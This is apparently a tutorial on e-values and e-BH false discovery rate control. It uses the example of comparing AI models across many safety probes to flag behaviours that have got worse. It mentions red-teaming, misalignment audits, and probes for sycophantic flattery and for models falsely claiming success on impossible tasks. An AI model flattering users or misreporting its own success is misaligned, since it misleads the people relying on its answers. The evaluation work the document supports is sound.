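# E-values and false discovery rate control for finding worse behaviours across many AI safety probes

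## What does it mean to flag a behaviour as worse?

Before releasing a new model, an AI developer usually runs it and an older one through many tests and looks for behaviour that has got worse. Some of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Others come from red-teaming, where testers write prompts to provoke harmful or dishonest answers. With hundreds of tests, some results will look worse by chance alone. An evaluator would like a short list of behaviours that really did get worse, with a proven limit on the average share of chance findings in it. E-values and false discovery rate control are statistical tools for making many comparisons at once. An e-value measures the evidence against a single hypothesis, and false discovery rate control limits the average share of mistakes in a list of findings.

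Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit in which an investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions on each model compared, using some 2,100 scenario descriptions, and a judge model scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic reported a "slight regression" in overall misaligned behaviour compared with the earlier Claude Opus 5, and an improvement on Claude Mythos 5. It added that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios. Smaller audits also involve many comparisons. Petri, an open-source audit tool that Anthropic has used on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, comes with more than 170 scenarios and 38 judging dimensions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

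### Two hundred probes

Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with an older baseline model on m = 200 probes. Each probe is a set of test prompts, with a scoring rule, aimed at one behaviour. For example, one probe might consist of 300 prompts in which a user shows off a bad business plan, with a judge model marking whether each answer is flattery. Both models answer the prompts, and the probe yields one comparison between them.

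Suppose the baseline flatters the user in 60 of 300 answers (20%) and the new model in 69 (23%). This difference may be due to chance, because models answer with some randomness and the 300 prompts are only a sample of those the evaluator could have written. With samples of this size, chance alone typically moves the difference by about three percentage points. The evaluator may also not care about very small changes, so before looking at the results she sets a margin, such as two percentage points. The null hypothesis for this probe is then that the new model's long-run rate of flattery, as opposed to its rate in these 300 answers, is at most two points higher than the baseline's.

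In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) built a tolerance of this kind into a test for a single behaviour. Their null hypothesis is that the distance between the two models' distributions of behaviour scores is at most some ε. They suggest that a company fine-tuning its own model might choose a generous ε, while a regulator checking that a deployed model still matches the certified one might allow very little or no change. Their test detects shifts in either direction, whereas the evaluator with 200 probes wants to detect only shifts for the worse.

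An evaluator flags a behaviour when she rejects its probe's null hypothesis and reports the behaviour as worse. The flag is true if the behaviour worsened by more than the margin and false otherwise. If flattery really rose by one point, flagging it is still a false flag because the rise is within the margin. The evaluator can't tell from the list of flagged behaviours which flags are false.

### Flagging without correction

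Evaluators usually test a single comparison with a p-value, a number that falls below any level t with probability at most t when the null hypothesis is true. If flattery has not worsened, the p-value has at most a 5% chance of falling below 0.05. The power of a test is the probability that it flags a behaviour that really is worse. At 80% power, the test flags eight out of ten such behaviours on average.

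Suppose she flags every probe with a p-value below 0.05, and the new model is no worse on any probe. If each test has a false positive rate of exactly 5%, she should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false flags. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) does the same calculation for 1,000 true null hypotheses and gets 50. The chance of at least one false flag also rises quickly with the number of tests. For independent tests at the 5% level, *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) puts that chance above 64% with twenty tests and above 99% with a hundred.

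A more realistic case is a model that has got worse in a few ways. Suppose ten of the 200 behaviours are truly worse and each test has 80% power. The evaluator can expect 8 true flags and, from the other 190 behaviours, 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false ones, so more than half of a typical list is wrong. The 5% limits how often an unchanged behaviour gets flagged, not the share of flags that are false. That share depends on how many behaviours are truly worse, which the evaluator does not know in advance. If a hundred were worse, the same rule would give about 80 true flags and 5 false ones.

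Evaluators have the same problem when they rank models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six open models on 1,497 shared questions. He found that claims that one model ranks above another held up only in an analysis that compared the models question by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

### An e-value is the payoff of a bet

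An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null, as small p-values are. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain the definition through a contract between Forecaster, who believes the null hypothesis, and Skeptic, who doubts it. Skeptic pays Forecaster one dollar and receives E dollars once the data are in. The contract fixes in advance what E will be for each possible outcome. Forecaster is happy to accept because, if the null is true, the average payout is at most one dollar. If E turns out to be 30, Forecaster's belief looks doubtful, because Skeptic has turned one dollar into thirty in a bet that Forecaster thought did not favour Skeptic.

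In the flattery probe, the evaluator plays Skeptic and bets that the new model flatters more than the margin allows. The crudest bet pays 20 dollars if the p-value is at most 0.05 and nothing otherwise. Under the null, its expected payoff is at most 20 × 0.05 = 1 dollar, so the payoff is a valid e-value. Better bets pay more as the evidence gets stronger, but they take some care to design.

The reciprocal of a p-value, 1/p, is not a valid e-value. Ramdas and Wang describe 1/p as the payoff of the best bet in hindsight, whereas an e-value is the payoff of a bet chosen before seeing the data. An e-value's expected value under the null can be at most 1, but the expected value of 1/p is infinite when p is uniformly distributed under the null. An e-value of 100 is therefore stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.01. In their example of a two-sided test on a normal statistic, the p-value drops to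 0.01 when the statistic reaches about 2.58, while one of their e-values reaches 100 only when the statistic is about 3.27.

A small e-value does not show that the behaviour is unchanged, because the evaluator may have bet too timidly to detect a change. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, point out that a contract that costs one dollar and always pays back one dollar is a valid e-value, but it will never make money however false the null hypothesis is.

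To get a flag out of an e-value, choose a level α and flag the behaviour when E is at least 1/α. At level 0.1 the threshold is 10. The justification is Markov's inequality, and it takes one line. Write 1{αE ≥ 1} for the quantity that equals 1 when E reaches the threshold and 0 when it does not. This quantity never exceeds αE, so under the null hypothesis

$$P(E \ge 1/\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\alpha E \ge 1\}\big] \le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[E] \le \alpha.$$

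In betting terms, a player in a game that is fair or worse has at most a one in ten chance of multiplying their money by ten or more. The argument assumes nothing about the distribution of E beyond its expected value.

Richter and colleagues used the same threshold, with a stronger inequality that lets the tester check after every batch of prompts. They fine-tuned the safety training out of three open models. They then tested whether toxicity had changed, at level 0.05 and with ε set to zero. For Llama 3, the test detected even the altered versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared unaltered models with themselves, false detections stayed below 5%.

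Even if each test is valid on its own, an evaluator who applies the threshold of 10 separately to 200 probes could expect as many as 20 false flags, because the chances of a false flag add up across tests.

### Error rates for a whole list

She needs a limit that applies to the list. The false discovery proportion, or FDP, is the share of false flags in the list she produced. If three of twelve flags are false, the FDP is 0.25. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) follows the usual convention that an empty list has an FDP of 0. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected value of the FDP over repetitions of the whole evaluation. The family-wise error rate, or FWER, is the probability of making at least one false flag.

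Suppose she could run the entire evaluation four times, and got a list of ten flags with one false, a list of eight with none false, a list of twelve with three false, and an empty list. The four FDPs are 0.1, 0, 0.25 and 0, and their average is just under 0.09. Two of the four lists contain a false flag. If she kept repeating the evaluation, the average FDP would approach the FDR, and the fraction of lists with at least one false flag would approach the FWER.

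Xu, Solari and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, treat both rates as expected losses. For the FDR, the loss is the FDP; for the FWER, it is 1 if the list contains any false flag and 0 otherwise. The first loss is never larger than the second, so the FDR is never larger than the FWER, and a method that limits the FWER also limits the FDR. The two rates are equal when no behaviour has worsened, because any flag then makes the FDP equal to 1. So if the evaluator keeps the FDR at or below 0.1 and the new model is no worse on any probe, she will flag nothing at least 90% of the time.

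The results of different probes may also vary together, which statisticians call dependence. Anthropic's judge scored every transcript on every dimension, so an odd batch of transcripts could move several scores at once. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes the same problem in AI evaluations generally, where comparisons share test items and their statistics are correlated as a result. The expected number of false flags is 9.5 under any dependence, because expected values add up, but the 64% and 99% figures assume independence. Dependence can also undermine a method's limit on the FDR. E-values are useful here because Wang and Ramdas proved an FDR limit for them under arbitrary dependence, meaning with no assumption about how the probes vary together.

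### Which error rate to limit

Flagging an AI behaviour as worse usually leads someone to read the transcripts, write new prompts and run the comparison again. An evaluator with money for perhaps twenty such investigations can accept a couple of wasted ones, and would rather do that than miss a real regression. Limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) suits this situation. *Hidden Multiplicity in Multiway ANOVA* (2014) recommends it in genetics and brain imaging for the same reason, since researchers there pick candidates from a large set and then test them more rigorously.

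Limiting the FWER makes her miss more of the worse behaviours. The simplest way to hold it at 0.1 over 200 probes is to test each one at 0.1/200 = 0.0005. For a normally distributed statistic, a one-sided test with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 21% power at that stricter level, so she would find about two of the ten worse behaviours. Methods that limit the FDR also lose power, but usually less, because their threshold relaxes as more probes show strong evidence.

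The FWER is the better choice when a single flag can trigger an action that is expensive or hard to undo, such as cancelling a release or publicly accusing another company's model of having become less safe. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) makes roughly the same distinction, with FWER methods for confirmatory claims and FDR methods for screening. It also stresses that an FDR target applies to the list as a whole. A journalist who quotes the most alarming entry from a list of twenty with a 10% FDR target cannot say that this entry has a 10% chance of being false.

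### What "certify" means

Here, certifying a list of worse behaviours means reporting it with a proven bound on its expected share of false flags. The bound is 0.1 in the 200-probe case. The proof is about the procedure that made the list, and it holds only if the e-values given to that procedure are valid.

Because the bound is on an average, an individual list can be much more than 10% false. A procedure that produced a flawless list nine times in ten and an entirely false one the tenth time would have an FDR of exactly 0.1. Markov's inequality limits this somewhat, since the FDP is non-negative. With the FDR at 0.1, the chance that half or more of the list is false is at most 0.1/0.5, or one in five. The list doesn't prove any individual entry, so each still needs its follow-up.

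The bound also does not cover behaviours missing from the list. Some may be unchanged, others may have worsened on probes with too few prompts to show it, and a behaviour that no probe targets cannot appear. A flag is a judgement that the new model does worse than the baseline by more than the margin, on prompts like those in the probe, so a behaviour that was already bad in the baseline can stay just as bad without being flagged.

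## How is a comparison on one probe turned into an e-value?

When both models answer the same prompts, each prompt gives the evaluator a pair of results. Suppose a probe has 300 prompts, each asking for a task that no model can complete, and a model fails a prompt if it claims to have succeeded. Both models fail 51 prompts and both pass 219. They differ on the remaining 30, of which the new model fails 21 and the baseline fails 9. The new model therefore fails 72 prompts in total (24%), and the baseline fails 60 (20%).

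Statisticians call the 30 prompts with differing results discordant pairs. The other 270 add the same number of failures to both models' totals, so they don't affect which model has more. With a margin of zero, the null hypothesis is that the new model is no worse than the baseline, which means that in the long run it fails in at most half of the discordant pairs. In this probe, the new model failed in 21 of the 30, or 70%.

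Pairing also removes noise, because a prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If the two models had answered separate sets of 300 prompts, the difference between these failure rates would typically vary by about 3.4 percentage points by chance. With the pairs above, it varies by about 1.8. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, tested whether compressed language models lose accuracy. They estimate that ignoring the pairing would typically overstate the uncertainty in such comparisons by a factor of about 2.2.

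### A likelihood-ratio bet

A likelihood ratio divides the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. Suppose the evaluator suspects that the new model is the one that fails in 70% of discordant pairs. At the edge of the null hypothesis that share is 50%. Each pair in which the new model fails then contributes a factor of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each pair in which the baseline fails contributes 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. In betting terms, she starts with one dollar and stakes 40% of her money at even odds on the new model failing, pair after pair. If the new model fails in S of n discordant pairs, she ends with

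$$E = 1.4^{S} \times 0.6^{\,n-S}.$$

To see that this is an e-value, let q be the true long-run share of discordant pairs in which the new model fails. The expected value of one factor is

$$1.4q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.6 + 0.8q,$$

which is at most 1 whenever q is at most one half. For independent prompts, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, (0.6 + 0.8q)ⁿ, and this is also at most 1. The evaluator doesn't know n in advance, but that does no harm. A prompt on which the models agree multiplies her money by 1, so the expected factor for any prompt, discordant or not, is at most 1. The argument does need independent prompts and a judge that treats both models alike, and real probes can fall short on both counts.

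With 21 pairs against the new model and 9 against the baseline, E = 1.4²¹ × 0.6⁹ ≈ 11.8, which exceeds the threshold of 10 for a single test at level 0.1. The result is sensitive to a few pairs. A split of 18 to 12 would give 0.93, and 24 to 6 would give 150.

The same kind of ratio works without a baseline. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use it in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* to test whether an AI system's pass rate falls below a fixed target. With a target of 90% and a suspected rate of 80%, each failure multiplies the e-value by 2 (0.2/0.1) and each pass multiplies it by 0.89 (0.8/0.9).

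### Choosing the bet when the true share is unknown

The choice of 0.7 does not affect validity, since any share above one half gives a valid e-value by the same argument, but it has a large effect on power. If the true share is 0.7, the logarithm of E grows by about 0.082 per discordant pair on average, so E typically reaches 10 after about 28 pairs. In that case, no other bet on these pairs makes the logarithm grow faster on average. Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, explain that statisticians judge e-values by the expected logarithm because maximising it also minimises the expected number of observations needed to reach the threshold.

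A wrong guess about the failure rate can produce a small e-value even when the evidence is strong. Suppose a larger probe has 300 discordant pairs, and the new model fails in 180 of them. An ordinary one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.0003. The bet on 0.7 turns one dollar into 48 cents, because staking 40% each time is too much when the new model fails in only 60% of the pairs. The bet on 0.6 turns one dollar into 420 dollars.

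An evaluator who can't guess the share can divide her starting dollar among several bets and add up their returns. The total is an average of e-values, so its expected value under the null is also at most 1. Illustrative results for both splits are below.

| Share she bets on | Split of 21 to 9 | Split of 180 to 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.2 | 420 |
| 0.7 | 11.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 5.1 | below 0.001 |
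| a third of the dollar on each of these | 7.7 | 140 |
| evenly spread from 0.5 to 1 | 4.8 | 59 |

The three-way mixture is always at least a third of its best component. Even a reduction to a third is small compared with the drop from 420 to 0.48 that can occur without the mixture. But every component must bet on a share above one half. A component that bet on a share of 0.3 would grow when the baseline is the worse model, so the mixture would no longer be an e-value for the null hypothesis that the new model is no worse.

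She can also estimate the share before each pair from the pairs already seen, and bet on that estimate, or bet nothing if it is below one half. For example, if the new model failed in seven of the first ten pairs, she might estimate (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) ≈ 0.67 and use factors of 1.33 and 0.67 for the eleventh. Ramdas and Wang show that the product remains valid as long as each estimate uses only earlier data, because each factor then has an expected value of at most 1 whatever came before. The final e-value may depend on the order of the prompts, so she should fix the order before looking at any results.

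Richter and colleagues used a small neural network to choose the bets in their test for shifts in behaviour. After each batch of prompts, they retrained the network on all batches so far to set the bet for the next one. A test can also combine mixing with learning. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025), which uses e-values to check that a model's average error stays below a limit, describes a version that splits the money among several betting strategies.

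### Margins and graded scores

The bet can also include the evaluator's margin, written δ. For each prompt, let D be 1 if only the new model fails, −1 if only the baseline fails, and 0 if the two results agree. The expected value of D is the difference between the failure rates, and the null hypothesis is that it is at most δ. The evaluator picks a stake λ and multiplies her money by

$$1 + \lambda(D - \delta), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

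The upper limit on λ prevents the factor from being negative. Under the null hypothesis, the factor's expected value is 1 plus λ times a number that is zero or less, so it is at most 1. With δ = 0 and λ = 0.4, the formula reproduces the factors 1.4, 0.6 and 1.

With a margin of 0.02 and the same stake, the factors become 1.392, 0.592 and 0.992. Prompts on which the models agree now count slightly against a flag, since each is evidence that the gap is small. The 300-prompt probe has 270 such prompts, so its e-value drops considerably, from 11.8 to 1.06. Halving the stake to 0.2, which is close to the best choice in hindsight, raises the e-value only to 1.9. The observed gap of four points is good evidence that the new model is worse, but weak evidence that it is worse by more than two points.

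The margin also affects which prompts are worth running. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping prompts on which the models are unlikely to differ. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions, and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Dropping these questions left 2,116 of the 2,472 discordant pairs in a comparison with a heavily compressed version of the model. When the margin is zero, this saves nearly half the computation. When the margin is positive, the evaluator has to set it for the reduced set of prompts, because dropping prompts this way enlarges the gap between the models' failure rates.

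Many judges give a graded score, such as 0.8 for a seriously harmful answer and 0.1 for a slightly harmful one. The same formula works for these scores if D is the new model's score minus the baseline's, a difference that lies between −1 and 1. With δ = 0 and λ = 0.4, a difference of 0.8 multiplies the money by 1.32 and a difference of 0.01 by 1.004. Ramdas and Wang state more generally that if a non-negative quantity Z has a mean of at most μ under the null, then Z/μ, the constant 1 and any weighted average of the two are e-values. Setting Z = D + 1 and μ = 1 + δ gives the formula above.

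The best stake depends on the mean and variance of D, which the evaluator doesn't know. As with pass/fail results, she can mix several stakes or update the stake from past data. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) instead derives stakes for a number of observations fixed in advance. It designs them so that the resulting confidence intervals match the efficiency of the usual normal approximation while remaining valid in small samples.

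Reducing graded scores to pass or fail discards evidence. Kübler and colleagues compared a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B with the original on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored answers by their overlap with correct ones. They got a p-value of 0.00001 with the graded scores, but 0.042 when they counted every score above 0.5 as a pass. If each prompt is run several times, they advise averaging the runs into one graded score per prompt, because treating the runs as separate pairs could make the evidence look arbitrarily strong without any new prompts.

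Richter and colleagues build in their tolerance ε differently. Their null hypothesis limits the expected value of each factor to 1 + ε, so they divide every factor by exp(ε), which is at least 1 + ε. This shrinks every factor, so the e-value can be expected to grow only if the new model's behaviour differs enough from the baseline's to offset the division.

### Models that answered different prompts

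Sometimes the evaluator has no pairs, for example because the old results come from a different sample of prompts. Turner, Ly and Grünwald's e-value is made for this case. In its simplest form, the evaluator takes one answer from each model at a time. She names the failure rates she suspects, say 20% for the baseline and 30% for the new model, and compares each with their average, 25%. The factors are:

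- 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 if the new model fails, and 0.70/0.75 ≈ 0.93 if it passes;
- 0.20/0.25 = 0.8 if the baseline fails, and 0.80/0.75 ≈ 1.07 if it passes.

If both models have the same failure rate θ, the new model's factor has expected value 1 + x and the baseline's has expected value 1 − x, where x = (θ − 0.25) × 4/15. The answers are independent, so the product has expected value (1 + x)(1 − x) = 1 − x², which is at most 1 for any θ. If the new model's failure rate is lower than the baseline's, the expected value is even smaller.

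*Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) extends the method to null hypotheses with a margin. The evaluator replaces the average with whichever pair of failure rates allowed by the null hypothesis is closest to the pair she suspects. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For suspected rates of 20% and 30% and a margin of two percentage points, the closest permitted rates are about 23.9% and 25.9%.

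The e-value is much smaller when the results are not paired. With 60 baseline failures and 72 new-model failures in separate sets of 300 prompts, the bet on 20% and 30% gives an e-value of 0.6. Even the best bet in hindsight, on 20% and 24%, gives only 2.0, compared with 11.8 for the paired version of the same totals. Turner and colleagues note that a test Abraham Wald published in 1947 also leads to e-values for two separate samples, but that those e-values grow more slowly than their own.

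### P-values and e-values on the same model comparisons

The usual p-value for paired pass/fail results comes from McNemar's test, which also uses only discordant pairs. In the exact one-sided version, the p-value is the probability of a split at least this unfavourable to the new model if each discordant pair were equally likely to favour either model. With 21 pairs against the new model and 9 in its favour, the p-value is 0.021.

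In February 2026, Kübler and colleagues at Amazon applied this test to versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 that had been altered to run faster or more cheaply. Most of the alterations were quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The six benchmarks had 25,282 questions in all and covered reasoning, science, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. For the 70B model, the team dropped the mathematics benchmark because of a scoring fault and used the remaining 20,282 questions.

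Kübler and colleagues combined the six benchmarks in three ways. The pooled test adds up the discordant pairs from all six. The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the clearest fall and uses simulation to estimate how often chance would produce one as clear. The third test uses Fisher's method to combine the separate p-values into one. They counted a model as significantly worse if any of the three resulting p-values was below 0.05. In theory this rule could raise the false alarm rate to 15%, though in their simulations it stayed lower.

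Rerunning the unaltered 8B model produced 331 discordant pairs through rounding errors alone, but they split 163 to 168 and no test flagged a loss. The smallest loss the study highlights is 0.3 percentage points, with a pooled p-value of 0.025, for the 70B model with its working memory of earlier text (the KV cache) stored in 8 bits. A smaller loss in the results also meets the study's rule. An 8B model with 8-bit weights lost 0.11 points, and the max-drop and Fisher p-values were both about 0.013. The pooled p-value was 0.21 because pooling obscured a split of 17 to 4 on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

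Kübler and colleagues did not compute e-values, but they published the counts needed to do so. An evaluator who expected small losses might have bet on a share of 0.55. The table shows the results of that bet and of a bet spread evenly over shares from 0.5 to 1.

| Altered model | Discordant pairs against and for it | Pooled p-value | E-value, bet on 0.55 | E-value, spread bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
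| Llama-3.3 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 and 395 | 0.025 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 and 1,042 | 0.000017 | 4,900 | 310 |

For the 70B model, the p-value is below 0.05 but neither e-value reaches 10. The best fixed bet in hindsight would have given 7.3, so no better guess at the share would have reached 10 either. For the 8B model, which lost 0.79 points, both methods give overwhelming evidence. The bet on 0.7 from the earlier example would have given an e-value near zero for both models, because their true shares are much closer to one half.

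### Converting a p-value into an e-value

An evaluator who has only a p-value, perhaps from a published comparison or a test with no obvious betting version, can convert it to an e-value with a p-to-e calibrator. This is a decreasing function f with an area of at most 1 under its curve between 0 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is uniformly distributed, this area is the expected value of f(p). P-values that tend to be larger than uniform can only lower this expected value. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) points out that the best calibrators, those that no other calibrator beats everywhere, are therefore decreasing probability densities.

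A simple example is

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}} - 1,$$

where the area is 2 − 1 = 1. It turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9. In the opposite direction, *E-values* (2019) shows that there is essentially only one conversion, 1/e, capped at 1. Converting the 9 back thus gives a p-value of 1/9, or about 0.11. Ramdas and Wang use this round trip to show how much evidence conversion loses, and they advise against converting back and forth.

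The loss depends on the calibrator and on the strength of the evidence. The square-root calibrator turns the 70B model's p-value of 0.025 into an e-value of 5.3, slightly more than the direct bet on 0.55 gave. It turns the 8B model's p-value of 0.000017 into about 240, compared with 4,900 from the direct bet. Another calibrator, 0.1 × p^(−0.9), would give about 1,970 for the 8B model but only 6.3 for a p-value of 0.01. Choosing a calibrator is a bet on how small the p-value will be, so the evaluator has to choose before she sees it. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* proposes learning the calibrator from earlier p-values when they arrive one after another.

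The crude bet that pays 20 dollars if the p-value is at most 0.05 is also a calibrator. For a single test at level 0.05, it is as powerful as the p-value test, since it reaches the threshold of 20 exactly when that test rejects. But it pays the same 20 dollars for the 70B model as for the 8B model, even though the evidence against the 8B model is far stronger. An evaluator with many probes needs e-values that can grow well beyond 20. Wang and Ramdas warn that if she can get e-values only by converting sound p-values, their e-value method for lists will typically be no more powerful than the standard p-value method. When she has the prompt-by-prompt results, she can bet on them directly instead.

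## How does the e-BH procedure limit false flags under any dependence?

Once every probe has an e-value, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding which probes to flag. Flagging every probe with an e-value above 10 is too lenient, because with 200 probes it allows up to 20 false flags on average. Wang and Ramdas proposed a stricter rule called e-BH, which adapts the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH), the standard way to limit the FDR with p-values.

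With m probes and an FDR limit of α, e-BH has three steps:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. For each k from 1 to m, compare the k-th largest e-value with the threshold m/(kα).
3. Find the largest k at which the e-value reaches its threshold, and flag the k probes with the largest e-values. If no e-value reaches its threshold, flag nothing.

For 200 probes at level 0.1, the threshold is 2,000 for the largest e-value, 1,000 for the second, 200 for the tenth and 10 for the last. The threshold falls with k because one false flag is a smaller share of a longer list. It makes up all of a list of one, but only a tenth of a list of ten. An evaluator who wanted to limit the FWER would use the first threshold, 2,000, for every probe, which amounts to testing each probe at level 0.0005.

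The e-value of 11.8 from the probe with impossible tasks looks weak by this standard. e-BH would flag that probe only in a list of at least 170 probes, because the threshold for any shorter list is above 11.8. It would flag a probe with an e-value of 4,900, like the one for the 8B model with an 8-bit cache, even if no other probe qualified.

### An example with five probes

Suppose an evaluator has only five probes and sets α = 0.1. The e-values below are invented for illustration.

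| Rank k | Behaviour | E-value | Threshold 5/(0.1k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flattery | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | False claims of success | 22 | 25 |
| 3 | Leaking private data | 12 | 16.7 |
| 4 | Helping with fraud | 1 | 12.5 |
| 5 | Insulting the user | 0.5 | 10 |

Every e-value is below its threshold, so e-BH flags nothing. But the first three would each pass the single-test threshold of 10, two of them comfortably.

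If the third e-value were 17 instead of 12, it would reach its threshold of 16.7, and e-BH would flag the top three probes. The e-values of 40 and 22 would still be below their thresholds of 50 and 25, but e-BH uses the largest k for which the kth e-value reaches its threshold, even if the larger e-values miss theirs. Stronger evidence of leaks would therefore cause e-BH to flag flattery too.

### The proof

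Let N be the set of true null hypotheses, m₀ their number, and R the number of flags. If e-BH flags anything, the smallest flagged e-value is at least m/(αR), because that is the threshold at k = R. Every other flagged e-value is at least as large. So for each flagged probe i,

$$\frac{1}{R} \le \frac{\alpha E_i}{m}.$$

Each false flag adds 1/R to the FDP. Replacing 1/R with the larger quantity on the right gives

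$$\mathrm{FDP} = \sum_{i \in N,\ i\ \text{flagged}} \frac{1}{R} \;\le \sum_{i \in N,\ i\ \text{flagged}} \frac{\alpha E_i}{m} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i \in N} E_i.$$

The last step adds the e-values of true nulls that e-BH did not flag. They are non-negative, so the sum can only grow. If the list is empty, the FDP is 0 and the inequality still holds. Taking expected values on both sides gives

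$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i \in N} \mathbb{E}[E_i] \le \frac{\alpha\, m_0}{m} \le \alpha.$$

Dependence does not affect the proof because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the terms vary together. For example, suppose two bets each pay 20 dollars with probability 1/20 and nothing otherwise. Their expected total payoff is 2 dollars whether they are independent or always pay out together.

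This works only because the proof has already removed R, the number of flags. R depends on all the e-values at once, so the expected FDP is hard to calculate without knowing how the probes are related. But the inequality between the FDP and the sum of e-values holds for every possible set of results, before any averaging. An evaluator whose judge scores each transcript on dozens of dimensions can therefore use e-BH without modelling how the scores are related, as long as each probe's e-value is valid on its own.

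The same argument fails for p-values. BH flags the k smallest p-values for the largest k at which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, so e-BH is BH applied to 1/E. Each flagged p-value satisfies 1/R ≤ α/(m p), so the FDP is at most α/m times the sum of 1/p over the true nulls. But 1/p has an infinite expected value when p is uniform, so the resulting bound on the expected FDP is infinite. Proofs for BH have to use something else, such as independence or a particular kind of positive dependence.

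The factor m₀/m makes the bound lower than α. If 10 of 200 behaviours are truly worse, the FDR is at most 0.1 × 190/200 = 0.095, and if 100 are worse, it is at most 0.05. Since the evaluator doesn't know m₀, she can guarantee only that the FDR is at most 0.1. Wang and Ramdas also construct a case in which the FDR equals αm₀/m, so no smaller bound holds for all e-values.

The proof uses only the fact that every flagged e-value on the list is at least m/(αR). e-BH gives the longest list with this property. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) points out that any other list with this property has the same guarantee, and that nothing similar holds for p-values.

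### Where the bound is loose

According to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), e-BH often has an FDR far below its target in practice, so it misses real effects. The bound in the proof is loose for two reasons. Flagged e-values are usually larger than the threshold, and the excess counts towards the bound without adding to the FDP. The bound also includes the e-values of true nulls that were not flagged.

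Wang and Ramdas recover some of this loss with an optional step before the sorting, called boosting. e-BH only checks which thresholds an e-value has reached, so rounding each e-value down to the nearest threshold, or to zero if it is below 1/α, would not change the list. If the evaluator knows an e-value's distribution under the null hypothesis, she can multiply the e-value by a factor b, as long as the expected value of the result under the null, after rounding, is at most 1. The proof then applies to the rounded values under any dependence.

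For example, in the probe with 30 discordant pairs and the bet on a share of 0.7, about 41% of the bet's expected payoff when the models are equally good comes from splits less extreme than 21 to 9. Those splits pay about 5 dollars or less, too little for a flag, so she can give up their payoffs and multiply the rest by 1/0.59, or about 1.7. This raises the e-value for the 21 to 9 split from 11.8 to about 20.

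Wang and Ramdas report that boosting factors between 1.3 and 10 are common in stylised settings. But boosting requires knowing more about the null distribution than the basic procedure does. She can work out that distribution from the number of discordant pairs if the results are pass/fail, the prompts are independent and the margin is zero. She usually can't do this with graded scores, so the only safe factor is then 1.

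### Compound e-values

The proof needs less than a full set of valid e-values. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the FDR stays at or below α as long as the expected values of the null e-values add up to at most m. Some may then exceed 1 if others are small enough. Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Asymptotic and compound e-values*, call non-negative statistics with this property compound e-values. The condition is

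$$\sum_{i \in N} \mathbb{E}[E_i] \le m,$$

and it must hold whichever hypotheses turn out to be the true nulls.

The simplest compound e-values come from weighting. Before seeing any results, the evaluator gives each probe a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to m, and multiplies each e-value by its weight. If she suspected flattery and false claims of success from the start in the five-probe example, she might choose weights of 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The weighted values are then 60, 33, 12, 0.5 and 0.25, and e-BH now flags the first two probes. If she had suspected the last two behaviours and reversed the weights, the largest value would be 20 and she would flag nothing. Choosing the weights after seeing the e-values would break the guarantee.

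Averages of compound e-values are also compound e-values, which helps when a method involves chance. For example, if a method splits the prompts at random, using one half to choose its bets and the other half to place them, different splits produce different lists of flagged probes. Ignatiadis and colleagues describe how to combine such lists. If a run at level α flags R of the m probes, they assign m/(αR) to each flagged probe and 0 to every other probe. They then average each probe's values over the runs and apply e-BH to the averages.

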